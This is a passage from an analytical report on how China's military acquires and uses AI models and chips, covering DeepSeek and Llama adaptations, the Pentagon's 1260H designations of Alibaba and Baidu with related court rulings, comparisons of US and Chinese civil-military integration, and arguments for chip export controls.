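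According to Cheung and Lau, private companies won most of the contracts for DeepSeek-based tools. One winner they describe is Shanxi 100 Trust Information Technology, from a coal-mining region in northern China. It builds computers around Huawei's processors and AI chips and is eligible for classified projects. Its military contracts, worth tens of millions of yuan, were for AI hardware, and its customers include the PLA and a state-owned maker of rockets and satellites. A company like this can install DeepSeek's models without asking DeepSeek, so its contracts are not evidence that DeepSeek sold to the military.

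The same is true of the P60, an autonomous military vehicle that Norinco, a state-owned arms maker, unveiled in February 2025. It can carry out combat-support tasks at 50 kilometres an hour, and Reuters describes it as "powered by DeepSeek". DeepSeek had released R1 only weeks earlier, so Norinco may have added the company's software late to a vehicle it had already designed.

Some other uses appear to have involved only downloading the model. Beihang University, which does military aviation research, applied for a patent on using DeepSeek to help drone swarms deal with small, slow, low-flying targets. A senior engineer at the Shenyang Aircraft Design Institute, who helped develop two Chinese fighter jets, said a team there was using DeepSeek in its research.

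Claims about performance deserve more suspicion. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University said that their DeepSeek-based system assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, and that human planners would need 48 hours. Reuters could not verify this, and the comparison looks contrived because the planners would have only about 17 seconds for each scenario.

PLA researchers also have doubts about DeepSeek's models. According to Cheung and Lau's summary, they complain that R1 is too large for small autonomous vehicles, and that the "more compact" V3 reasons less deeply and sometimes assigns targets too aggressively. But DeepSeek built R1 from V3, and both have 671 billion parameters, so V3 is not more compact. Either the PLA researchers or Cheung and Lau made a basic mistake, which is another reason to be careful with technical claims in this literature.

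### Llama and the PLA's intelligence tools

PLA researchers were adapting an American model before DeepSeek became well known. In June 2024, researchers from the PLA's Academy of Military Science and two civilian universities described ChatBIT, a tool for open-source intelligence, the analysis of public material such as news reports. They built it from a 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama and trained it on about 100,000 military dialogues. When journalists reported this in November, Meta said the PLA's use of Llama was unauthorised and broke the company's rules.

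The ChatBIT researchers downloaded a file that Meta had published for everyone, and Meta could do nothing about it. Hardly anyone would conclude from their paper that Meta works for the PLA, and a PLA tender that names Qwen likewise does not prove that Alibaba is helping the PLA.

The comparison with Meta has limits. Meta's licence banned military use, and DeepSeek's licence for V3, released in December 2024, also ruled it out "in any way". A month later DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence, a short standard text that allows any use. Many developers choose that licence because it is simple, so the change is poor evidence that DeepSeek wanted military customers. But it means the PLA can run R1 without breaking DeepSeek's terms. More importantly, Meta could safely refuse a PLA request for help, which would be much harder for a Chinese company.

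*Artificial Eyes* (Haver, 2025), written for the threat-intelligence company Recorded Future, is the broadest survey of the PLA's use of language models for intelligence work. It draws on PLA newspapers, academic papers, patent applications, procurement records and contractors' publicity. Haver judged it very likely that the PLA and China's arms industry had built intelligence tools with models from DeepSeek, Zhipu, Alibaba and Tsinghua University, and that they had also used foreign models from Meta, OpenAI and BigScience, an international research project. The tools reportedly process intelligence data, write reports, answer questions and help with early warning.

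Part of the evidence linking DeepSeek to the PLA is a defence contractor's claim that it gave the military a DeepSeek-based model for open-source intelligence. If the claim is true, the model is another outside company's product. Haver also warns that companies selling such tools have a reason to exaggerate. Patent applications are weak evidence too, because they describe designs and not necessarily working systems. In one from December 2024, a state-owned defence institute proposed training a military model on reports from spies, intercepted signals and satellite images. Haver could not tell how far the PLA would adopt such tools or how well they would work.

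OpenAI's place on Haver's list is a reminder that a developer may not have consented to the use of its proprietary model, even though the model runs on the developer's own servers. A customer can hide behind a false name or a middleman, as Anthropic says Chinese developers did with thousands of fraudulent Claude accounts.

Patent applications are good evidence that Chinese military researchers also use Nvidia's chips, but not that Nvidia helps them. Reuters found 35 applications that referred to Nvidia's A100 chip, from the PLA's National University of Defense Technology and seven civilian universities with a history of defence research. Only 15 of these institutions' AI patents cited Huawei's Ascend chips. The United States banned exports of the A100 to China in September 2022, and Reuters could not determine whether the universities had obtained theirs before then.

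### What American officials allege

In June 2025 an unnamed senior State Department official accused DeepSeek of willingly supporting China's military and intelligence operations. The official said DeepSeek appeared more than 150 times in procurement records from the PLA and the Chinese defence industry, and that the company had provided technology services to PLA research institutions. A department spokesperson repeated the general accusation to Reuters in October. DeepSeek did not reply to Reuters' questions about military uses of AI.

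The 150 mentions are the same kind of evidence as the tenders that Cheung and Lau examined. They are as consistent with downloads and outside companies' products as with sales by DeepSeek. The claim about technology services is much more serious because it would make DeepSeek a supplier. But the official did not publicly identify a contract, date or institution, so nobody outside government can check it.

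In November 2025 the Financial Times reported on a White House memorandum, based on declassified intelligence, which alleged that Alibaba was helping the PLA with operations against targets in the United States. According to the memorandum, the company gave the Chinese government and the PLA access to AI services and to customers' data, including payment records, and its employees told the PLA about "zero-day" software flaws, which the software's maker does not yet know about. The newspaper could not verify the claims. Alibaba called them completely false and blamed someone who wanted to undermine President Trump's trade deal with China.

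Legal obligation, rather than eager cooperation, may explain the memorandum's claim about software flaws. Since 2021, Chinese rules have required companies to report flaws in their products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours, and Western researchers have found that the ministry shares such reports with the intelligence services. In December 2021 the ministry suspended an information-sharing partnership with Alibaba's cloud business for six months because, after an Alibaba engineer found a severe flaw in Log4j, a widely used piece of software, the company told the software's maintainers without promptly telling the ministry. This does not refute the memorandum, but it shows that the ministry deals with Alibaba partly as a regulator.

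### Alibaba and Baidu join the 1260H list

The 1260H list is named after a section of a 2021 defence act. On 8 June 2026 the Pentagon added 65 entities to it, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *Pentagon Adds 65 New Entities to the 1260H List* (2026). After some removals, the total rose from 134 to 188, according to Liu's *Pentagon blacklist raises spectre of investment curbs for Chinese tech firms* (2026). The new names included Alibaba and Baidu. Tencent, which also develops AI models, had been on the list since 2025, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon accuses Alibaba, Baidu and BYD of aiding China's military* (2026).

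The published grounds for designating Alibaba and Baidu are very short and identical. The Department of Defense's *Notice of Availability of Designation of Chinese Military Companies* (2026) describes each company as "indirectly affiliated" with SASAC, the Chinese body that oversees companies owned by the central government. It also calls each a "military-civil fusion contributor" because it is affiliated with the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, the regulator in the Log4j case. Neither entry mentions the PLA or AI.

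Other entries do allege military or intelligence ties. According to the notice, the camera maker Hikvision is "directly affiliated" with the PLA, and the security company Qihoo 360 is affiliated with the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service. The Pentagon may have classified evidence of similar ties for Alibaba and Baidu. But the published grounds cite only their dealings with an industrial ministry, which is not part of the military, so those dealings don't establish any of the five connections.

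In December 2024, Congress made affiliation with certain Chinese bodies enough to put a company on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies, and defined affiliation as "close formal or informal association". These bodies include SASAC and the industry ministry as well as the PLA. Most large Chinese technology companies probably have some association with one of them. China's embassy in Washington accused the United States of "overstretching the concept of national security", according to ABC News' *Pentagon adds tech giant Alibaba, electric car maker BYD* (2026).

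A listed company can still do business in the United States. But since 30 June 2026 the Pentagon has not been allowed to sign or renew contracts with it, and a year later the ban will widen to cover the company's products and services even when the Pentagon buys them through someone else, as Holland & Knight (2026), another law firm, explains. The Pentagon also may not hire a contractor whose lobbyists represent a listed company. After the June update Alibaba fired dozens of its Washington lobbyists, according to a source cited in *Alibaba wins injunction against Pentagon contract restrictions tied to China blacklist* (Baptista and Chen, 2026).

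Alibaba and Baidu both reject the label. An Alibaba spokesperson denied that the company has a military role or takes part in military-civil fusion, according to Global Times' *Alibaba sues US defense department over 1260H tag* (2026), an article in Chinese state media. The company says it builds its products for retail, logistics and business customers rather than for defence or intelligence. This claim is compatible with the PLA tender that named Qwen, because a company's purpose in building an open-weight model does not determine who uses it.

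In June Alibaba sued the Pentagon in California, arguing that its listing had no factual or legal basis and that the process was unfair (Tang 2026, *Alibaba sues the US Defense Department*). On 26 October a federal judge ordered the government not to deny Pentagon contracts to companies because they share lobbyists with Alibaba. The order lets Alibaba keep those lobbyists, but it remains on the list while the rest of its case continues.

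### How much proof does the Pentagon need?

Chinese companies have challenged the Pentagon's lists in court since 2021, and the rulings help in judging how much a listing proves. The phone maker Xiaomi won the first important case. In January 2021 the Pentagon listed it under an older law, relying mainly on its investments in 5G and AI and on a state award to its founder, Lei Jun, for contributing to Chinese socialism. Judge Rudolph Contreras blocked the listing two months later, noting that 5G and AI were becoming standard in consumer electronics and that about 500 entrepreneurs had received the same award. He also read "affiliated" in the law to mean common ownership or effective control, which the Pentagon had not shown. In May the Pentagon agreed to remove Xiaomi from the list.

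Under the 2024 definition, the Pentagon would no longer need to show control. It also benefits from a lenient standard of proof, which Judge Garcia (2026) set out for the D.C. Circuit in *SZ DJI Technology Co., Ltd. v. United States Department of Defense*. The Pentagon needs only "substantial evidence", meaning whatever "a reasonable mind might accept as adequate", and judges must uphold a finding that meets this test even if they would have decided differently. The standard is higher in an ordinary civil lawsuit, where the side that brings the case must show that its account is more likely true than not.

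The Pentagon can list a company on little evidence, as it did with DJI, the world's largest drone maker. It concluded that DJI knowingly received help from China's military planners, relying on an article about a government programme that recognised the company as one of 1,636 "National Enterprise Technology Centers", which get tax breaks and subsidies. The agency that runs the programme also helps plan for military mobilisation. DJI objected that the article didn't show it had received any of the benefits, but the court thought the Pentagon could reasonably infer that it had. DJI also argued that Volkswagen and Nissan had the same status but weren't on the list. Garcia replied that the Pentagon need not investigate every similar company before listing one.

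The Pentagon still lost part of the case. It had also found that DJI contributes to China's defence industry, but had blacked out its entire explanation. A lower court upheld the listing in 2025, partly because of DJI's role in military-civil fusion, according to a summary by the law firm White & Case. In August 2026 the D.C. Circuit ruled that the lower court had wrongly supplied its own reasons in place of the Pentagon's, and told it to reconsider. The lower court may now read the blacked-out explanation. The Pentagon has since given new reasons for listing DJI, including a direct affiliation with the People's Armed Police, so the company could stay on the list even if it wins.

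Four days later Hesai, which makes laser sensors for cars, won the ruling on advance notice that Judge Lin relied on in Anthropic's case. The Pentagon had argued that a warning would give companies time to hide their ownership. In *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd v. United States Department of Defense* (Garcia, 2026), the court was not persuaded, because Hesai is publicly traded and already knew the Pentagon was interested in it. The court did not decide whether Hesai has military ties, and it left the listing in place while the Pentagon repeats the process.

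The case of WuXi AppTec, which develops and makes drugs for other companies, is more useful for judging weak connections. The Pentagon gave three reasons for listing it in June 2026: a fund tied to a state-owned aircraft maker held 5.32 per cent of its shares, the company had allegedly done studies with universities that a defence-industry agency supervises, and a subsidiary had worked on a single study with a PLA hospital. On 7 August, in *WuXi AppTec Co., Ltd. v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), a judge of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia found that the listing was probably arbitrary and suspended it, writing that the Pentagon's justifications "stray from the record".

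When the June list came out, WilmerHale wrote that the Pentagon had successfully defended its use of the 1260H law. The Pentagon then lost at least part of three cases in less than two weeks. Alibaba can cite these rulings, but its case is in California, where the D.C. Circuit's decisions are not binding. A court win for either side doesn't settle whether a company works for the PLA, because a company can stay on the list over a tie to an industrial ministry or get off it because the Pentagon explained its decision badly.

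### Baidu, Zhipu, Moonshot and state direction

Baidu's joint laboratory with the state-owned defence manufacturer CETC is the closest reported military tie of any of these developers. Their research on command and control involves sharing expertise and probably staff. SASAC oversees CETC, so the laboratory might be one reason the Pentagon considers Baidu "indirectly affiliated" with SASAC, but the Pentagon's notice gives no details. The laboratory dates from 2018, before today's language models, so it is weak evidence about Baidu's current work.

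A January 2024 report about Baidu proved much less damaging than it first looked. The South China Morning Post reported that a PLA university laboratory had tested a military AI system on Baidu's Ernie chatbot, and Baidu's shares fell by more than 11 per cent in a day. Baidu replied that it had no partnership with the university and that the researchers must have used the public version of Ernie. Their paper contained nothing that contradicted this. Ernie was not open-weight at the time, but anyone with an account could send it questions.

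The only evidence of military sales by iFlytek, which also trains large language models, concerns iFlytek Digital, a former subsidiary that ranks first among the nontraditional vendors in McFaul and colleagues' data. This makes it hard to say how far iFlytek itself is involved.

The United States restricted exports to Zhipu (now Z.ai) in January 2025, saying that its AI research advanced China's military modernisation. Zhipu said that the decision had no factual basis. The Commerce Department did not explain whether it meant sales, joint work with the PLA or research under state direction. The public evidence is weaker than the accusation, since Haver found only that the PLA and its suppliers very likely used Zhipu's models. Tsinghua University researchers founded Zhipu out of research done there, and the university has won PLA contracts, but those contracts were with the university rather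 than the company.

Moonshot AI, the maker of Kimi, does not appear in the Reuters review or in Haver's incomplete list of developers, so neither source contains evidence that it works with the PLA. This is only mildly reassuring, because the PLA could download Kimi's open weights without leaving a procurement record.

The strongest connection, state direction of a developer's research for military ends, has the least public evidence. In the best-documented case of official pressure on a leading developer's research, the Financial Times reported in August 2025 that Chinese authorities had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on Huawei's chips instead of Nvidia's. DeepSeek tried, ran into persistent technical problems and went back to Nvidia's chips for training. The authorities' reported aim was to make China less dependent on American technology, and the report did not connect the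 request to the PLA.

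## Is China better than the United States at joining civilian and military AI?

China is probably not better than the United States at joining civilian and military AI. The available measurements suggest that the United States connects its civilian and military sectors more closely, but much of the Chinese data is old, and nobody has measured AI separately. Many American officials nevertheless think China is ahead, while Chinese analysts tend to think the United States is.

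### Two countries that each think the other is ahead

In *Guns and butter*, a study of patents, Raymond Wang of MIT describes a common worry among politicians that China has an "authoritarian advantage" because its leaders can set ambitious targets and pursue them with a "single-minded determination that democracies lack". Some military writers also think the strategy is working, including Lee (2025), who concludes in *The Role of Military-Civil Fusion in PLA Strategy* that fusion has sped up the PLA's modernisation.

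The Strategy Bridge's *In Military-Civil Fusion, China is Learning Lessons from the United States* describes Chinese policymakers' efforts to adapt American methods. Liao and Arostegui (2026), in *Can the 15th Five-Year Plan Fix the People’s Liberation Army’s Procurement Bottlenecks?*, write that Beijing has studied the American defence industry for ways to increase competition and reduce waste. Officials in both countries also have a reason to describe the rival as ahead, because it helps them argue for money or reform.

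Part of the disagreement comes from two meanings of "fusion". President Trump's 2020 proclamation defined it as acquiring foreign technology for the Chinese military. Liao and Arostegui, who both work at the US Army War College, count such acquisition among the policy's biggest successes. But China could be good at getting technology from abroad and still be poor at moving technology from its own companies to its army.

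### Four channels and a Soviet check

In 2025 Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, published a measure of the domestic exchange. It covers four channels through which the civilian and military sectors can share resources:

1. Research, as when a university laboratory works on a military problem.
2. Technology and know-how, as when a software company sells to the armed forces or an arms maker uses a civilian invention.
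3. Facilities, such as a supercomputer or test site that both sectors use.
4. Investment, as when private investors put money into defence companies.

Looking at several channels helps avoid mistaking one impressive programme for general success. For example, China's fusion funds announced enormous sums, but investment is only one channel.

Ding checked the measure against the Soviet Union, which historians largely agree was worse than the United States at joining civilian and military technology. Soviet planners gave the armed forces first claim on scientists, materials and factories, but secrecy kept most military inventions away from civilian industry, which had little advanced technology to offer in return. A measure that ranked the Soviet Union above the United States would therefore be measuring something else, such as military spending or state control. The check is good at catching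 an error that large, but it is less helpful for China, whose large private technology industry makes the comparison with the United States much closer.

The United States scores nearly three times as high as China on Ding's measure. The reliability of this result depends on the indicators behind it, and one of them shows how easily the size of the gap can change.

### How many firms can work for the military?

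About 22,000 of China's 27 million private firms, or 0.08 per cent, held defence licences. The comparable American figure is nearly 60,000 of 6 million firms, or 1 per cent. By this indicator, the United States is about twelve times as integrated as China.

Most of the gap in percentages comes from China having four and a half times as many private firms. In absolute numbers, the American lead is less than threefold. The percentage better measures how much of the civilian economy takes part in defence, while the absolute number better measures how many companies an army can turn to. China's millions of shops and restaurants lower its percentage, but they don't make the PLA's software any worse.

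The two totals may also count different kinds of business. Six million is roughly the number of American firms with employees, and the United States has more than 25 million businesses without employees. If many of China's 27 million firms are equally small, the comparison makes China look less integrated than it is.

The American armed forces are also a bigger customer. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated military spending in 2024 at $997 billion for the United States and $314 billion for China. That works out to about 60 firms per billion dollars in the United States and 70 in China. The comparison is rough, because the licence figures are older and a dollar buys more in China, but on this measure the United States has no lead.

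The Chinese count is uncertain too. Liao and Arostegui write that the PLA had approved about 2,000 civilian firms as suppliers by 2019, one-eleventh of Ding's figure. The two numbers probably refer to different kinds of approval, since Chinese suppliers may need several certificates, depending on the work.

| Way of comparing | China | United States | American lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of firms | 0.08% | 1% | about 12 times |
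| Number of firms | 22,000 | nearly 60,000 | 2.7 times |
| Number of firms, with Liao and Arostegui's Chinese figure | 2,000 | nearly 60,000 | about 30 times |
| Firms per $1 billion of military spending | 70 | 60 | none |

According to Liao and Arostegui, many supposedly private Chinese defence firms are subsidiaries of state-owned conglomerates. Removing these subsidiaries would lower the Chinese count, though nobody knows by how much. One of them, China Far East International Tendering, presented itself as a civilian contractor but belonged to the state-owned electronics maker CETC. In 2024 it was implicated in a major leak of classified information while acting as a purchasing agent for a PLA unit.

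Counting firms also gives a boot supplier the same weight as a developer of language models. Each country has only a handful of frontier developers, so a single contract with one of them could matter more for military AI than a thousand new licences.

### What patents cite

Raymond Wang's study tracks inventions instead of companies, using all 116,097 active defence-related patents in a commercial database that were published between 2012 and 2022. Patents cite relevant earlier patents. If a patent for a military drone cites a patent for a civilian battery, Wang counts this as a flow of knowledge from the civilian sector to defence, or spin-on. If a later patent for a crop-spraying drone cites the military drone patent, he counts it as a flow from defence to the civilian sector, or spin-off. He then keeps only the citations between organisations in the same country.

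The civilian-to-defence flow is about 9.3 for the United States and 2.9 for China, according to figures Ding cites from the patent study. This threefold gap is close to the one in Ding's overall measure, but it does not independently confirm that measure because Ding's paper draws on the patent study.

*Guns and butter* finds that China can produce knowledge flows on a large scale, but inefficiently. It concludes that claims of an authoritarian advantage need qualification. If current trends continue, Wang expects the United States to keep its lead, especially in its defence sector's ability to use advanced civilian technology.

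Wang admits that the measure is noisy, and some of the likely errors favour the United States. American law requires patent applicants to disclose the relevant earlier inventions they know about, so American patents tend to have long citation lists. Chinese applicants have no equally demanding duty. An American engineer and a Chinese one could therefore borrow the same amount from civilian industry but file patents with very different numbers of citations.

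Leaving out foreign citations also lowers the Chinese figure. A Chinese missile patent that cites an American civilian chip does not count, although the missile's designers have used civilian technology. This exclusion is sensible for a study of how well a country's own sectors work together, but it makes the figure less useful to an American planner who wants to know what the PLA can obtain.

Patents are an especially weak guide to modern AI. Developers keep many of their training methods secret and publish others as papers, code or open weights. A PLA laboratory that downloads a DeepSeek model and adapts it to military reports may never apply for a patent. The study's data also end in 2022, the year OpenAI released ChatGPT.

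### Old figures and newer policies

Several of the Chinese figures in Ding's measure are from 2007 to 2019, so the oldest describe the system that Xi Jinping set out to change.

The Chinese government has since continued its reforms. By 2022 it had set up more than 30 industrial bases that offer tax breaks, subsidies and infrastructure to civilian firms willing to do defence work, according to Liao and Arostegui. The armed forces have introduced pricing rules for civilian contractors and published catalogues of the equipment they want. There may also be more competition, judging by McFaul and colleagues' bidding data for 2023 and 2024.

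Beijing has also adopted a broader policy, "national strategic integration", which aims to connect the economy, political system, society and armed forces in the service of national security. *National Strategic Integration and the Building of China's Strategic Power* (Tai Ming Cheung, 2023) describes it as the successor to military-civil fusion and the most sweeping version yet. *Back to the Future* (Cheung, 2025) still calls the policy opaque and "in its infancy". The policy change is a good reason to distrust a score based on figures from 2010, but there is no evidence yet of how much a new score would differ.

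The American figures would also need updating to include the Pentagon's agreements with frontier developers and its exclusion of Anthropic. New figures might show that civilian and military AI have become more integrated in both countries, with the ranking unchanged.

None of the indicators in Ding's measure is specific to AI, and the answer for AI could be different. A measure for AI might count the frontier developers that sell directly to the armed forces and the models available on classified networks, and track the time between a model's release and its first military use. The United States clearly leads on the first two in public records, although Chinese companies have more reason to hide such sales. China may do well on the third, because the PLA can use the country's many open-weight models without waiting for a contract.

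### State conglomerates, secrecy and weak supervision

Ten state-owned conglomerates dominate the Chinese arms industry. They have easier access to state finance than private competitors, and their chief executives hold the rank of vice-minister. Liao and Arostegui think this gives the executives influence over the officials who are supposed to supervise them. Contracts therefore often have vague specifications, weak performance targets and flexible deadlines.

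The disadvantage is hard to measure. Liao and Arostegui cite a 2024 study by the think tank CSIS, which found that Chinese state-owned companies among the world's 500 largest earned a return of 1.2 per cent on their assets, compared with 3.2 per cent for private Chinese ones. But those companies include banks and oil producers. The slow progress on improved engines for the J-20 stealth fighter is a better example because it comes from the defence industry.

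Private companies that want military work face complicated licensing and strict secrecy rules. They also have weak protection for their inventions, which is a serious problem for a small AI company whose main asset may be a method that a larger competitor could copy.

In *Modernizing a giant*, Dupont-Sinhsattanak (2025) used case studies and the accounts of listed Chinese companies to assess the effects of military-civil fusion. The policy made state-owned firms more efficient and gradually brought private firms into the defense industry, but mostly as suppliers to the conglomerates, which still receive larger subsidies. Dupont-Sinhsattanak concludes that only the conglomerates can assemble advanced weapon systems. Sichuan Tengden's sale of a combat drone to the PLA may be an exception.

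Procurement records may understate private firms' role in military AI because of subcontracting. If CETC wins a contract and buys the software from a start-up, the award notice lists only CETC. The same happens in the United States, where a Pentagon contract with Lockheed Martin may pay for the work of many smaller firms.

The PLA also has trouble supervising private suppliers. It sends military representatives to check their work, but has been short of staff with the right technical knowledge. By 2022 civilians on contract made up about 80 per cent of these representatives, according to Liao and Arostegui. Many came straight from private companies and did not understand military procedures, and even state media said they needed significant retraining. Hiring them does integrate civilian experts into military work, but it has not yet produced good supervision.

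Corruption makes all of this worse. In 2023 and 2024 the leadership purged senior generals from the Rocket Force and the department that develops and buys equipment. Transparency International gave Chinese military procurement 24 points out of 100 in its 2020 Government Defence Integrity Index, half the Asia-Pacific average. Liao and Arostegui argue that anti-corruption campaigns treat the symptoms, because no independent legislature or other outside body can check what the PLA buys.

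They do not think the reforms have failed, and they credit cooperation between universities, private firms and research institutes with helping produce hypersonic weapons, drone swarms and AI-enabled command systems. But a parade or prototype can show that a weapon exists without showing how much private companies contributed to it.

### What PLA authors complain about

China's military journals contain similar doubts. *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND study by Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026), reviews more than 100 articles on military AI published from January 2024 to July 2025 in 16 academic journals and the Chinese news media.

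PLA researchers often complain about a shortage of data. An AI system that looks for submarines needs recordings of submarines, but sensors work poorly underwater and few suitable datasets exist. Data on complex air combat are also scarce, and civilian companies cannot easily fill such gaps because they have no recordings of air battles either. The researchers propose collecting more data during exercises, creating artificial data and designing algorithms that can learn from fewer examples.

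They also worry about the people who will use the systems. One article in the PLA's newspaper said that however good a violin may be, "what really matters is the skill of the player". The PLA has long criticised its officers for "five incapables", which include failing to judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions or cope with surprises. Some authors fear that an officer who relies on AI will overlook explanations the system does not offer, or miss errors that no human would make.

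One proposed remedy is for the PLA to lend staff to large national construction projects that use AI, then bring them back once they have experience of working with it. In logistics, Wang and colleagues expect the PLA to borrow heavily from Chinese industry, which already has automated warehouses, self-driving vehicles and the world's largest drone business. They found reports from several regions of PLA units using AI to manage supplies, but only conceptual discussions of using it to speed up battlefield decisions or help autonomous weapons cooperate.

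These articles are useful because their authors have little reason to invent weaknesses in their own armed forces. They may still exaggerate those weaknesses, since a researcher who wants a grant for synthetic data benefits from describing a shortage of real data. The RAND researchers could read only the abstracts of some papers, and they warn that academic writing may not match what military units do. Successful systems are also more likely than failed ideas to be secret.

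These complaints also don't show which country is ahead, because American experts criticise their own side too. Bresnick, Probasco and McFaul write in *China’s AI Arsenal* that Pentagon purchasing has long moved "at a glacial pace" and that American personnel urgently need better training in AI. An earlier CSET study, *China’s Military AI Roadblocks*, used 59 Chinese articles from 2020 to 2022 to list obstacles that Chinese defence experts saw, but cautioned that the two armed forces are difficult to compare directly.

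### Is China catching up?

Bresnick and colleagues argue that China is closing the gap in military AI, and that the PLA's quick, cheap prototypes speed up its learning even when some fail. China is also strong in robotics, batteries and advanced manufacturing, which are useful for building large numbers of drones.

Bresnick and colleagues still give the United States the advantage in computing power, technical talent and operational experience. The PLA has fought little in recent decades, so it lacks combat data and practice. The war in Ukraine has shown that an army with good drones must also train operators quickly and avoid destroying its own aircraft. They expect rapid experiments to keep the gap between the two armed forces narrow, but they do not claim that China leads.

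Some Chinese military researchers are more confident. In February 2026 Wu Ji and colleagues at the PLA's National University of Defence Technology said a "new nationwide mobilisation system" had boosted defence technology in recent years, according to The Star's *How China is beating the US in new weapons race* (2026). As employees of a military university, they have a reason to praise national policy. They also complained that American technology controls were getting stricter and mainly targeted defence technology. Such controls make cooperation at home more important because they leave the PLA with fewer foreign suppliers.

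In *China's Pursuit of Defense Technologies*, Kania (2023) doubted that fusion would ever be as seamless as the Communist Party hoped. But she thought it could be especially influential in newer fields such as AI, robotics and space, where the American lead was less secure.

An army can also improve quickly without much integration. If a state-owned institute builds a better targeting system with its own staff, the PLA becomes stronger without any help from the civilian sector. Evidence that China is catching up in military AI is therefore only indirect evidence that fusion is working.

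### Integration and compulsion

Integration, meaning what the civilian and military sectors share, is different from compulsion, the state's power to make companies take part. Soviet officials could give orders to almost any factory, yet the two sectors shared little. Most American developers sell to the Pentagon because they want the business, although the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic showed that refusing its terms can be expensive.

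The Chinese state has more power to compel cooperation than the American state does but, by the available measures, has integrated civilian and military AI less. Liao and Arostegui think this power is partly responsible, because the party's campaigns for loyalty and control discourage the independence and risk-taking that new technology requires. Compulsion can also frighten companies away from military work, since a start-up that expects a state conglomerate to take its invention has good reason to stick to civilian customers.

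Chinese laws can compel companies to work with the military, but they don't show that the two are closely integrated, as some American officials infer. It would also be a mistake to treat the Pentagon's contracts, which are a sign of integration, as proof that American developers had no choice.

The Chinese state's power to compel companies matters most in an emergency. Liao and Arostegui suggest that Beijing may tolerate inefficiency because it cares more about party control and rapid mobilisation in a crisis. If so, China's low scores in peacetime would be a poor guide to what its AI companies would do for the PLA in a war, when the state could use its mobilisation powers. But even with those powers, the state could not quickly teach officers to use AI or supply the military data that PLA researchers say they lack.

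## How are Chinese integration and state ties used to argue for competition?

American officials first cited military-civil fusion as a reason to keep technology out of China. Since 2024, a congressional commission, AI companies and the White House have also cited China's state ties, or just its progress, as a reason to build AI faster at home. Chinese officials make much the same argument about the United States.

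### "Anyone, anywhere in China"

Christopher Ford headed the State Department's nonproliferation bureau during the first Trump administration. By July 2018 he was arguing that any technology China could obtain would benefit its armed forces, a claim that the law firm Morgan Lewis (2018) discussed in connection with civil nuclear exports. In September, Ford (2018) repeated the claim at a conference on counterintelligence and export control. He said that if China can obtain a technology and Chinese officials think it useful to the military, "one can be quite sure that the technology will be made available".

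Export officials traditionally ask who will receive an item and what the buyer will do with it. Ford thought fusion made the answers unreliable, because a civilian buyer could pass the item to the military. He suggested asking instead whether the item could be valuable to "anyone, anywhere in China" in a way that would add to the country's military power. He applied the same reasoning to people. About four in five full-time graduate students in computer science and electrical engineering at American universities came from abroad, and Ford said that sensitive knowledge taken back to China would "inevitably" reach the military. He wanted officials to refuse more visas, screen more investments and persuade allies to be equally cautious.

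Ford's language became stronger over time. As Elmer reported in the South China Morning Post, he told American companies that a Chinese partner might have purely commercial intentions but would "be required" to hand over whatever the Communist Party wanted. In March 2020 he wrote that fusion left no one within Beijing's reach "any choice but to comply", in an article that he also posted on his website, New Paradigms Forum. The State Department promoted the article alongside Pompeo's Silicon Valley speech on a campaign page, U.S. State Department's *What is Military-Civil Fusion (MCF)?*

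As a statement of fact, this is overstated. Chinese law contains no such general duty, and most private technology companies did no defence work. CNAS called the administration's messaging "oft-hyperbolic" but accepted that the underlying concern was legitimate. Ford's presumption is easier to defend as a rule for licensing officials. They cannot take back a component once it has reached a weapons laboratory, so they may reasonably refuse a sale even when diversion is only a possibility.

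The strategy has since become a regular subject for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which Congress created in 2000 to report on the security effects of trade with China. Jeffrey Ding counted 23 references to military-civil fusion in the commission's 2018 annual report and 77 in its 2023 report. USCC's *Weapons Technology and Export Controls* (2023), part of the second report, credited fusion with "rapid progress" in military AI. Ding's count measures the attention given to fusion, not the evidence about it. Beijing stopped using the phrase in major public documents during the same period, so American interest grew as official Chinese material became scarcer.

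### The case for chip controls

In October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China as a whole, not only to known military buyers, as a regulator who accepted Ford's question would. A year later Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo gave a broader reason. According to the Atlantic Council, she said the United States was a couple of years ahead in AI and chips and "We cannot let them catch up". Keeping China behind is a different aim from keeping chips from the PLA, and it would justify the controls even if the PLA never obtained any.

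McFaul and Bresnick make the most careful argument based on military use in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* (CSET Emerging Technology Observatory, April 2026). They argue that China's best models come from commercial developers, who trained many of them on American-designed chips, and that the PLA is adopting those models, so slowing the developers should slow the PLA too.

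The evidence is a set of PLA procurement requests. In March 2025 a unit in Anhui province asked for a cyber operations training system that worked with DeepSeek and offered "intelligent attack". In August another unit asked for a DeepSeek-based system to translate documents, answer questions and analyse flight paths. In May 2025 a PLA research laboratory requested 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which the United States does not allow China to buy, to study how objects appear to radar-like and infrared sensors. An earlier request was for 10 million core-hours, equivalent to running 10,000 processor cores for about six weeks, on a supercomputer whose supplier could provide Nvidia chips.

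McFaul and Bresnick have seen hundreds of requests from 2023 to 2026 for American-designed AI hardware, but they say they cannot tell from these documents how much of it the PLA uses. Many requests also require Chinese technology. Nvidia's co-founder Jensen Huang has argued that the PLA "simply can't rely" on American chips because of the security risk. The requests show that some units want them anyway, but they don't show how many units received them.

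In *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (July 2026), C4ADS, a Washington research organisation that investigates illicit trade, examined purchases by universities and research institutions. It found at least 56 restricted chips in contracts from July 2025 to mid-January 2026. The chips cost 11.9 million yuan ($1.7 million) in total, or about $30,000 each.

The published examples have mostly civilian purposes and loose military connections. A state-owned telecommunications institute bought four A100 chips for a communications platform. Shanghai Maritime University wanted two A800s and ten gaming cards to control a container terminal remotely, and had not yet awarded the contract. The university concerned C4ADS because it had supplied a ship-design institute owned by a state arms manufacturer. A university for ethnic minorities bought a facial recognition server for "smart" classrooms.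 In that case C4ADS was worried about domestic repression, which is a different reason for restricting chips.

### How much can 16 or 56 chips prove?

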